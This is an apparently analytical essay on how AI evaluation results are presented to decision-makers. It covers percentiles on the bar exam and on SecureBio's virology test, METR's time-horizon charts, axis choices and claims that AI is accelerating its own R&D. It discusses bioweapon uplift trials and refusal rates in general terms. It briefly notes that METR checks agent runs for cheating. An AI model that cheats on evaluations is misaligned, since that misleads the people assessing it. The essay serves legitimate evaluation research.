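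A model's percentile depends on the spread of the group's scores as well as their average. A model that scores 7 points above the mean is at the 88th percentile when the standard deviation is 6, the 72nd when it is 12 and the 61st when it is 24. The same model therefore looks more impressive when it is compared with people who have similar scores.

A model's percentile also depends on how much effort the human participants make. If a quarter of them give up early and score close to zero, a model that only matches the median of the rest ranks at about the 63rd percentile instead of the 50th.

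Small groups make percentiles imprecise. Anthropic set its threshold on the RNA task at the 75th percentile of 57 people, so each person accounts for about 1.75 percentile points. If those 57 were a random sample of a wider population of experts, the threshold score would fall between roughly the 64th and 86th percentiles of that population, with 95% confidence. Even if a model outscored all 57, up to about 5% of the wider population might still outscore it.

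Once a model has outscored everyone in the comparison group, its percentile is 100. A later model could double that score and still have the same percentile.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4, then its newest model, had scored around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and the figure apparently came from a chart for an Illinois exam held in February, when most candidates are retaking the test after failing it in July.

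Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recalculated the percentile for other groups. He used a chart from the same state for July candidates. For first-time test takers, he estimated a normal distribution from official averages and pass rates.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
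| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row compares GPT-4 with only the first-time candidates who passed. Martínez's figures imply that about 30% of first-time candidates fail. GPT-4 outscored 62 in every 100 first-timers, including the 30 who failed, so it outscored about 32 of the 70 who passed, or 46%. Martínez reports the 45th percentile in his results and the 48th in his summary. Someone who hears that a model scored in the top tenth on the bar exam probably pictures it beating nine lawyers out of ten, but by this estimate it did slightly worse than the typical new lawyer.

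Even that comparison may overstate the model's relative ability, because candidates gain almost nothing by scoring far above the pass mark, and some presumably stop studying once they feel sure of passing.

Martínez's findings cast less doubt on GPT-4's score than on its percentile. When he repeated the multiple-choice part, GPT-4 answered 75.6% of questions correctly, against 75.7% in the original research. He doubted the essay marks because the graders had no official marking guide or training, and he calculated that a mark 9 points lower would move the essays from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th. But GPT-4's total of 298 was 28 points above the usual pass mark, so the claim that it passed was fairly safe. The researchers who ran the original test reject his conclusion about the percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

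He also showed how much GPT-4's percentile depends on the prompt testers choose. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right with bare instructions and 79.5% with worked examples and detailed instructions. The 8.6-point difference moved it from the 64th percentile of first-time test takers to the 87th.

### Virologists and the Virology Capabilities Test

A percentile on a dangerous-capability evaluation has more serious consequences. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to assess whether AI models can help with practical problems in virology laboratories. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists with an average of nearly six years of research experience wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing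 who had written it, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer with a web search. Of the 322 questions that remained, 221 included an image.

The virologists in the human baseline answered only questions chosen to match their declared expertise, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model in 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and beat 81%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% and beat 75%.

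Strict marking partly explains why specialists averaged only 22% in their own field. In the multiple-response version, each question has four to ten statements, and the answer counts only if the test-taker selects every correct statement and no others. Suppose a question has six statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 78% of the time. If the errors are independent, the virologist gets the whole question right 23% of the time (0.78⁶). A model that judges each statement correctly 87% of the time gets 43%. The gap between o3 and the experts could therefore reflect a difference of about 9 points per statement.

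SecureBio offers another explanation. The answer key records what several virologists agreed on, and individual virologists were worse than expected at finding that consensus, while models trained on the whole field's writing were good at it. In practice, virologists who get stuck ask their colleagues. The models' percentiles would probably have been lower against small teams of virologists, which may be the fairer comparison for a well-funded weapons programme.

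The same result can look different in other forms. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, which covers 27 models, rescales each score as (model − expert)/(1 − expert), so that 0 is the expert level and 1 is a perfect score. o3's result then becomes (0.438 − 0.221)/(1 − 0.221), or 0.28. An official could read that the model beats 94% of virologists, that it scores about twice their average, or that it has covered 28% of the distance from the average virologist to a perfect score. A reader can compute the last two descriptions from the two scores, but the percentile also requires the spread of the experts' scores. If officials react differently to the percentile, that could therefore be an omission effect.

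Some models have since outscored every expert who took the test, so their percentile cannot rise any further. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and reported a score of 52.0%. Only one earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also outscored every expert. Anthropic reported a score of 0.58 for Mythos 5.1, apparently on a version of the same test, since the expert average is also 0.221. If so, Mythos 5.1 scored about 6 points higher than GPT-5.5 but has the same percentile.

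Earlier OpenAI models had already reached the 100th percentile on two other SecureBio tests, one of molecular biology and one of work with dangerous human pathogens, so percentiles could not distinguish GPT-5.5 from them. The 100th percentile also does not necessarily mean that a model outscored every expert. SecureBio put GPT-5.5 at the 100th percentile on a test of very rare biological knowledge, even though one expert, who had answered just two questions, did better.

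Models that anyone can download now also score well. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's first open-weight model, Beam, with 12 others on the 107 text-only questions of a revised VCT. Experts averaged 21.1% on these questions, while Beam scored 52% and GLM-5.2 scored highest at 56.4%. These scores cannot be compared with results on the full test, which includes images.

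### What outscoring experts implies about harm

The press described the 2025 result as laboratory skill, but the models had answered written questions about laboratory problems. Chow, in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, reported for TIME that models outperformed virologists with doctorates at solving problems in wet labs, where scientists handle biological material. SecureBio left material it considered too dangerous out of the test, and says the test does not measure hazard as such because it covers standard methods that researchers use every day.

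Two experiments with novices suggest that the difference matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices averaged 5.1% on the VCT with ordinary internet access and 27.7% with AI models, which is above the average SecureBio reported for specialists.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested novices in a laboratory. Of the 77 with AI access, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks for producing a virus, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. The AI group did better at growing cells. Among participants who stayed for the whole study, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the internet group.

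The laboratory trial is the more relevant of the two for judging danger, but too few people finished to support firm conclusions. Its 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access might have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by three quarters. The models also dated from mid-2025. The two experiments show that novices with AI help can give expert-level answers on paper without any clear sign of expert-level results at the bench. An official who sees a percentile among experts learns only about the written answers.

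### Why an unfamiliar score needs a comparison

Despite these problems, there is a good psychological reason to report some comparison. According to the evaluability hypothesis, people give little weight to a number they cannot judge on its own, and more when they see it beside another. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. Students who saw only one had no idea whether 10,000 entries was a lot, so they tended to offer more for the one in good condition, although this difference was not quite statistically significant.

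A hiring exercise with 112 students gave a clearer result. One candidate had excellent grades and had written 10 programs in a special computer language, while the other had mediocre grades and had written 70. Students who saw both candidates offered the more experienced programmer about $2,000 a year more. Among students who saw only one, those who saw the candidate with better grades offered about $6,000 more than those who saw the other, because they knew what good grades were but not how many programs to expect.

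Similarly, an official who reviews AI models one at a time will find a capability score of 0.58 hard to judge. A statement that outside testers approved the safeguards is easy to judge, so it may dominate the decision. The score would probably count for more if the official saw it beside the scores of other models.

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) predicts how context changes judgments of a score. Without any context, readers rate high and low scores about the same. If they know the average, they sort scores into good and bad but hardly distinguish between two scores on the same side of the average. If they know the best and worst possible scores, their ratings rise steadily with the score, and more steeply when the range is narrow.

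A human baseline gives a model's score meaning, but it may also hide much of the progress above it. If officials know only that virologists average 22% on the VCT, they may see a model with 34% and a model with 58% as equally "better than experts". Adding other reference points, such as a novice's score and the best model's, should make readers more sensitive to the difference. The best argument for using a percentile is that its scale has a clear worst, middle and best value, but it only helps while the model is somewhere in the middle of the group.

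The reference point can also reverse a judgment. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one serving of ice cream valued 7 ounces in an overfilled cup more than 8 ounces in an underfilled one. By analogy, a model at the 90th percentile of novices might seem more capable than a better model at the 40th percentile of experts.

*General Evaluability Theory*, a later extension of the hypothesis, also covers cases where people wrongly predict how sensitive others will be to a value. Evaluators who work with the VCT every day may easily overestimate how much a minister learns from a score alone.

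### Above average, below average

A comparison can also distract people from a number they should act on. Fagerlin, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2004), in *If I'm better than you, then I'm ok*, ask readers to imagine a 6% risk of cancer and a drug that would reduce it to 3% but has serious side effects. They then add that the average person's risk is 3%. The drug would lower the reader's risk by 3 percentage points whatever the average is, so knowing the average gives little reason to change the decision.

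Their later experiment, *If I'm better than average, then I'm ok?* (2007), suggests that it does change decisions. The researchers asked 249 women visiting a hospital cafeteria to consider a pill that prevents breast cancer, and told them at random that their hypothetical risk was above or below average. Women in the above-average group rated themselves more likely to take the pill, at 2.79 on average against 2.23. An official might likewise see less need for extra safeguards after reading that a model is safer than average, even if the safeguards would prevent just as much harm. The women were imagining their own health, though, and regulating a company is a very different decision. Every participant received a comparison, so the result also doesn't show whether the below-average label reassured women or the above-average label alarmed them.

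In *Compared to What?*, Olsen (2017) found in experiments with 3,443 Danes that comparisons with similar organisations influenced their ratings of public services almost twice as much as comparisons with the past. Unfavourable comparisons also tended to have more effect than favourable ones.

In *How Historical and Social Comparisons Influence Interpretations of Performance Information*, Webeck and Nicholson-Crotty (2020) repeated the test with 300 American managers, half from government and half from business. All of them read that 79% of a school's students had passed a mathematics exam, and some also read one comparison. Everyone then rated the school from 0 to 100.

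| Comparison shown with the 79% pass rate | Average rating |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1 |
| 2% increase from last year | 74.4 |
| 2% decrease from last year | 73.9 |
| Top half of local schools | 78.2 |
| Bottom half of local schools | 63.3 |

Only the last group differed significantly from the managers who saw no comparison. In a second experiment, the managers saw both kinds of comparison together. A rank of seventh out of ten schools lowered ratings by 12 to 14 points, whether results had risen or fallen.

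These managers are closer to company leaders and officials than most participants in such research. Rutherford, Rabovsky and Darnley also found largely similar responses among public managers, students and the general public in *Compared to whom?*, so the basic pattern probably isn't limited to one kind of reader. But the managers may have been indifferent to past performance simply because a 2% change is small, while third and seventh out of ten are far apart. A doubling of a model's score since the last release would be a much stronger historical comparison.

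If the pattern carries over to AI, "more dangerous than most rivals" would probably alarm officials more than "safer than most rivals" would reassure them. The reassuring version would then be less misleading than critics fear. Developers would also have a strong incentive to choose rivals for the comparison that keep their own model out of the bottom half on safety.

### When every rival scores high

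In its report, Reflection judged Beam's risk against rival models. It rated the risk for biological weapons as "Limited", which under its framework means that the model does not materially help attackers over defenders or expand the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. On SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of the 13 models, but four others were within one point, so Beam is unremarkable compared with its rivals. However, all 13 models scored at least 48%, above a reference score of 31%, which is itself higher than the median expert's score. A reader who saw only the comparison between models would miss that every model outscored the median expert.

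Safeguards show the same pattern. Beam ranked second of the 13 models at refusing requests for high-risk biological information, but its refusal score was 64.6%, so it failed on more than a third of those requests. Most of the other models scored below 36%.

Reflection AI also ran a trial in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to plan the recreation of the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi K3 group 6.6, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's points. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The many zeros partly support that conclusion, but the trial had no group working without AI, so it was better suited to ranking the two models than to measuring how much either one helped.

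As with an older model that stays available, withholding Beam prevents little harm if attackers can already download a rival that succeeds and fails on the same tasks. A similar overall score is not enough, because the two models may fail on different tasks. Suppose each model solves 60% of the steps an attacker needs, and their failures are independent. An attacker who can use both, and can recognise a correct answer, solves 84% of the steps (1 − 0.4²), compared with 60% using either model alone.

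The right comparison also depends on who is deciding. A developer considering one release can reasonably ask what its model adds to those already available. A government can set requirements for every company's next model, so the level all the companies have reached matters more to it than how they rank. Reflection's report is useful to both because it shows the scores of Beam, its rivals and human experts together, whereas the word "Limited" alone would be useful only to the developer.

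## Trend charts and the choice of axis

A ranking of today's models gives a government little idea of what next year's will be able to do. Trend charts are the usual way to show how fast capabilities are growing. The best known comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and plots each model's time horizon against its release date. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), an article from The New York Times, describes investors who study the chart intensely and chief executives who have radically changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments.

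### How METR calculates a time horizon

The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a result that a computer can check. METR hires skilled professionals to complete them as quickly as possible and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. If three people complete a task in one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4). Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates.

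An AI agent, which is a model with software that lets it use tools, then attempts each task six times. METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating and fit a curve to the results. The curve assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the human time rises:

log-odds of success = β × log₂(h/t)

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled human, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the log-odds of success are zero and the model succeeds half the time. METR finds the values of h and β that best fit the model's results.

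Suppose the best fit is a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6. The curve then predicts success on 77% of half-hour tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. From this curve, a developer could truthfully report the model's time horizon as either two hours at 50% success or about 24 minutes at 80% success.

On a logarithmic scale, METR's points lie close to a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. For several years the horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The update used new, harder tasks because METR had warned that its older ones could not reliably measure horizons above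 16 hours.

### What a time horizon does not mean

The time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it would take a person. Many readers mistake it for how long an AI system can work on its own. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would, so a model with a 27-hour horizon may never work for 27 hours.

A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chances can vary widely from one task to another. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could recognise a correct result and retry indefinitely would therefore get about two thirds of these tasks solved.

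The horizon also depends on the kind of work. One of the original METR paper's main authors noted in a list of clarifications that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. At that ratio, a model with a ten-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 6 to 15 minutes in visual computer use. Even within software, METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, because someone who already knew the project would be faster.

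Press reports often turn the doubling of the horizon into a broader claim. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI was getting twice as good roughly every seven months. In the example above, doubling the horizon from two hours to four raises the model's success on one-hour tasks from 65% to 77%. That is a useful improvement, but few people would call the model twice as good at those tasks. Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, argues that a measure loses precision as it becomes a meme.

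METR is much more confident in the slope of the line than in any single point on it, because some errors would shift the points without changing the slope. If METR overestimated how long humans take on every task by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long by that factor. On a logarithmic scale, the whole line would move up and its slope would stay the same.

An independent reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), supports this. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts, which METR leaves out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were far less stable, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would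 make those tasks look shorter than they are. This bias could still affect the slope, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test it.

Equal distances on METR's axis don't stand for equal differences in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line along the axis. For AI, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than 2-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model can move through the easier range with a small gain in ability and appear to have improved a lot. However, this cannot explain much of the growth in 2026, because the leading models were already well past 30 minutes.

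### The same growth on two axes

A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year (2 to the power 12/3.6), while one that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold (2 to the power 12/7). The gap keeps widening after that, although the shorter doubling time sounds only about twice as fast. The table shows two such series, both starting at one hour.

| Months from start | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
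|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 6 | 1.8 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 12 | 3.3 hours | 10 hours |
| 18 | 5.9 hours | 32 hours |
| 24 | 11 hours | 102 hours |

If both series are plotted on a chart 10 centimetres tall with a linear axis that ends at 102 hours, the faster series climbs about one centimetre in the first year and the remaining nine in the second. The slower series reaches only about one centimetre after two years. To a reader, the first technology appears to have advanced explosively and the second hardly at all.

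On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 102 hours, both series are straight lines. The faster one ends at the top of the chart and the slower one about halfway up. A reader can quickly see that both grow steadily and one grows about twice as fast, but could easily miss that one horizon is now more than nine times as long as the other.

Both charts plot the same values. The logarithmic chart is better for seeing whether growth has sped up, because a change in the doubling time appears as a bend in the line. On a linear axis, steady exponential growth always seems to have taken off recently. A linear chart of the faster series drawn after 12 months, with the axis ending at 10 hours, would have had almost the same shape as the one drawn after 24. A policymaker who saw a new linear chart every year could conclude each time that progress had just taken off. The linear chart is better for showing how much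 longer the tasks have become, which may matter more to someone deciding whether today's safeguards are enough.

### Underestimating exponential growth

People who extend an exponential trend by intuition usually guess far too low, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias. In the classic experiments, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people the first few values of a rapidly growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to estimate a later one. It was not unusual for two thirds of the answers to be below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

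The economists Stango and Zinman (2009) later quantified the bias in a study of household finance. They modelled a person's estimate of an amount that grows at rate i for t periods as the starting amount times (1 + i)^((1 − θ)t), where θ measures the bias. The estimate is correct when θ is 0 and includes no growth when θ is 1.

The same test would work for AI. Suppose an official learns that the time horizon is 27 hours and must say what it will be in a year if it keeps doubling every 3.6 months. The right answer is about 272 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. An official who assumes the horizon will keep rising by 13.5 hours every 3.6 months, as it just did, would answer 72 hours, which corresponds to a θ of about 0.58.

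The question must include the condition "if it keeps doubling". Without it, an official who answers 72 hours might expect progress to slow, which could be a reasonable forecast. The test measures whether people can work out what a trend implies, even if they doubt it will continue.

In principle, a logarithmic axis removes the bias, because readers can extend a straight line with a ruler. But they then have to convert the line's height back into hours.

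### The COVID-19 experiments

In the spring of 2020, newspapers printed daily charts of an exponentially growing danger, some with linear axes and some with logarithmic ones. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) ran one of the most direct tests of the choice of axis with such a chart in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*. They showed 2,074 Americans a graph of total COVID‐19 deaths in the United States up to 18 April, with a logarithmic axis for 1,087 people and a linear axis for the other 987.

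Participants first reported how worried they were and which policies they supported. They then said whether deaths had increased more from 31 March to 6 April or from 6 to 12 April and answered a similar question about an invented infection. They also predicted total deaths a week ahead. Romano and colleagues called a prediction accurate if it fell within the 95% interval of a standard statistical forecast (roughly 49,000 to 63,000 deaths) and unreasonable if it fell outside the 99% interval. The percentages below follow from their regression results.

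| Outcome | Logarithmic axis | Linear axis |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about COVID-19 deaths | 41% | 84% |
| Correct about the invented infection | 10% | 92% |
| Accurate prediction | 30% | 41% |
| Unreasonable prediction | 64% | 53% |

Guessing would get about 50% of the questions with two possible answers right, so readers of the logarithmic graphs did worse than chance. They apparently read the height of the curve as if the axis were linear. On a logarithmic axis, a rise from 4,000 deaths to 12,000 takes up more height than one from 12,000 to 24,000, even though the later rise adds more deaths.

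The questions favoured the linear axis, however, because the researchers asked which period had added more deaths, and a linear graph shows that directly. If they had asked whether the growth rate was falling, the logarithmic graph might well have done better. The linear group also did better on the prediction task, which is a fairer comparison, but most people in both groups still made predictions outside the accurate range.

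The effect on attitudes was much weaker. People who saw the linear graph were slightly more worried about the health crisis, but the difference was not statistically significant in a direct comparison (p = 0.08). The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the policy questions, which covered closing businesses, how long to keep them closed, wearing masks and a tax to pay for the masks.

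Romano and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the axis changes policy preferences, because significant differences appeared once they added control variables. In that analysis, the linear group supported business closures less strongly but wanted them to last about two weeks longer. The controls are a problem because they include the answers to the comprehension and prediction questions, which participants gave after seeing the graph and which the graph strongly affected. Adjusting for these answers partly means comparing the few people who understood a logarithmic graph with the many who understood a linear one, and these groups may differ in other ways. The comparison without controls is more trustworthy because it relies only on random assignment.

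Read this way, the American result agrees with a Canadian one. Sevi and colleagues (2020) compared linear and logarithmic charts of COVID-19 cases and found no effect on support for confinement. However, in *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, Ryan and Evers (2020) found that participants shown logarithmic graphs predicted growth less accurately, thought COVID-19 less dangerous, and showed less support for government measures and less intention to take precautions. These effects were smaller among more educated participants but did not disappear.

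The studies' results may differ because comprehension is easier to change than opinion. By April 2020 most people had been reading about the pandemic every day for weeks, so one more graph was unlikely to change whether they supported a lockdown. A graph also can't increase support much if nearly everyone in the sample already supports the measure. Ryan and Evers asked about danger and personal precautions as well as policy, and some of those judgments may have been less settled.

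Officials probably have weaker prior opinions about AI time horizons than the public had about COVID-19, so a chart could influence them more. But it may mislead them in a different way. COVID-19 deaths were growing more slowly by mid-April, so the logarithmic curve flattened, and Romano and colleagues suggest that readers thought a peak was near. METR's line has stayed straight or bent upwards, so nobody would mistake it for a plateau. Readers are more likely to see a straight line and think the horizon grows by a few hours each year, when it is in fact multiplying. Experts may be misled too, since Romano and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even experts had trouble with logarithmic graphs.

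### Levels, growth rates and the range of the axis

Investors face a similar choice between price charts, which show an asset's value at each date, and return charts, which show its percentage change in each period. Given one starting price, a reader can work out either chart from the other. Glaser, Iliewa and Weber (2019) compared them in three studies with participants of differing expertise. People who saw return charts expected lower growth than people who saw price charts. But people expected higher growth when the researchers asked them for a return than when they asked for a price. Experience did not remove these effects, though they were weaker among people who were better at checking their first intuitions.

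METR's chart resembles a price chart. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the matching return chart would show a row of equal bars, one for each quarter, at about 78%. By analogy, officials would expect less progress from those bars than from a rising line. Researchers who test this will need to vary the question as well as the chart, because the same person may give different forecasts when asked "How long will the horizon be next year?" and "By what percentage will it grow?" Stock prices often fall, and investors have views about whether a rise will reverse, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI charts.

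Charts that can only rise may also increase concern. UCLA Anderson Review's *Graphic Presentation of COVID-19 Data Can Skew Perceptions of Risk* reports research suggesting that cumulative case counts could discourage reckless behaviour more than daily figures do. A cumulative count never falls, even when an epidemic is ending. A chart of the best AI result so far also never falls, because a weaker new model doesn't lower the record. A chart of every release would show the setbacks as well.

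The range of the vertical axis can matter as much as its scale. Huber and Huber (2019) found that people judged an asset riskier when a narrower range made the same movements look larger. In a chart of Anthropic's capability index, the line for the company's last three models climbs through 84% of the chart's height on an axis from 159 to 162, but looks flat on an axis from 0 to 200, where it climbs through about 1%.

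The usual advice to start the axis at zero is sensible for a share of tasks solved, where zero means that the model solved none. It does not help with an index whose zero is arbitrary, and it cannot be followed on a logarithmic axis, which has no zero. In these cases, it is better to mark a meaningful distance on the chart, such as the average gain over a year, so that readers can compare a new gain with something they understand, whatever range the designer chose.

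### Trends as evidence that progress is speeding up

In late 2026, the most important use of trend charts was to judge whether AI was accelerating its own development. Google DeepMind concluded in October that its progress had not sped up significantly. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen steadily even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

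A month later METR came to a very different conclusion about another company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. METR also thought that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the change.

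Both conclusions could be true, since they concern different companies, models and indexes. But DeepMind attributed one score above the old trend to unusual investment, while METR treated a run of such scores as a new, steeper trend. A chart cannot show which reading is right, because more computing power, better training methods and AI research assistants would all bend the line upwards in the same way. METR had other evidence on the cause, such as interviews and data on training, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

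Whether a trend chart shows AI progress accelerating can depend on which models it includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and no other change of pace. He argues that the internal models rule this out and raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several versions, including one without trend lines and one with only public models. A jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the data quite well.

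A one-time jump and a steeper slope lead to different forecasts. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, gains 6 extra points from one unusually good model, and then goes back to 15 points a year. A line across the year with the jump rises by 21 points, which looks like a 40% speed-up. Anyone who extends that line will forecast 6 points too many for the following year, and the error will grow by 6 points each year after that. Trend lines printed on a chart make one interpretation look like part of the data. A version without them would let officials see how much of the apparent acceleration comes from the analyst's choice of line.

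Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* used a more disciplined method, fitting several kinds of curve to past results and comparing how well each predicted results left out of the fit. On three of four measures, including the time horizon, it found strong evidence that progress had sped up compared with a single straight trend from 2023 onwards. The increase seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Testing the curves on left-out results matters because a line with an extra bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one.

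Even when progress has clearly accelerated, the size of the acceleration depends on the measure used. The time horizon now doubles about 1.9 times as fast as it used to. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses an OpenAI chart on which progress became about seven times faster. The chart shows how well 13 of the company's pretrained models, before any further training, predict text from its own codebase. It measures this by log-perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. The fitted line falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. This does not mean that OpenAI's models are becoming dangerous seven times faster, because a fall of 0.1 in log-perplexity has no known equivalent in harmful tasks. The ordinal-scale objection also applies, since spacing the scores differently would change the ratio.

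The success rate an analyst chooses can determine whether a model appears ahead of the trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above METR's trend line at 50% success, but on or slightly below it at 80%. Someone arguing that the model was ahead of the trend, or that it wasn't, could have chosen the chart that supported their case.

### Early warning and extrapolation

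The best argument for trend charts is that safeguards take time to build. Suppose a company decides that it needs stronger security once its models can complete 40-hour tasks, and that the work will take six months. If that task length doubles every seven months, the company must start when it reaches 22 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the company must start at about 13 hours. In the second case, a report that the current model is "below threshold" at 15 hours would reassure the company's leaders when the work should already have started.

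Extrapolating from METR's chart has worked fairly well over short periods, though recently the results have been too low. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January 2026 the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours in case progress was accelerating, but by March she thought this was much too low. METR reported 27 hours in November. That figure came from new tasks, so the comparison is rough, but both forecasts were closer than a guess that the horizon would stay at the five hours measured in January.

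Over longer periods the choice of trend matters much more. In its original paper, METR extended the slower trend and predicted that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, AI would get there in about June 2028 at the seven-month rate and in about September 2027 at the 3.6-month rate. Neither date is a reliable forecast of when AI could replace an employee for a month, because most month-long human projects involve working with other people and, as METR points out, its tasks do not.

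Results outside the main chart are a further reason for caution. METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on almost any task that a computer can grade, so models may well improve faster on these tasks than on others.

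Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He extends METR's results with a broader capability index and estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The 26.7-hour estimate weakens his argument because it is almost as long as the longest horizon METR reported two months later at 50% success, and horizons at 80% are normally several times shorter. Part of the gap therefore comes from the extrapolation rather than METR's measurements. But when Naam compares the same models, the estimated gaps are still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, and the messiness of real work could account for much of that.

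Naam's figures weaken claims about current usefulness more than they weaken the case for early warning. If the time horizon on real work lags the benchmark horizon by a constant factor, it still doubles at the same rate. With a 33-fold gap, it would reach the benchmark's current level in about five doublings, or 18 months at the present pace. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. A few months of data from one company cannot show whether the slower growth will last.

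People who know the chart well still disagree about the danger it implies. When the New York Times reporter asked METR's research leaders how likely AI was to begin improving itself explosively in 2026, their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%. An official assessing the risk of biological weapons would have to extrapolate even further from METR's tasks. A trend in results like those of the laboratory trial with novices would be much better evidence about that risk, but it would require repeating an expensive human trial with each new generation of models.

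## Error bars, ranges and sets of estimates

Each dot on METR's chart is an estimate, and the uncertainty around it can be large enough to change an official's conclusion. Testers can show this uncertainty with error bars, which mark a range around a score, or with several estimates plotted together. Either display can mislead a reader who doesn't know which errors it covers.

### What a confidence interval covers

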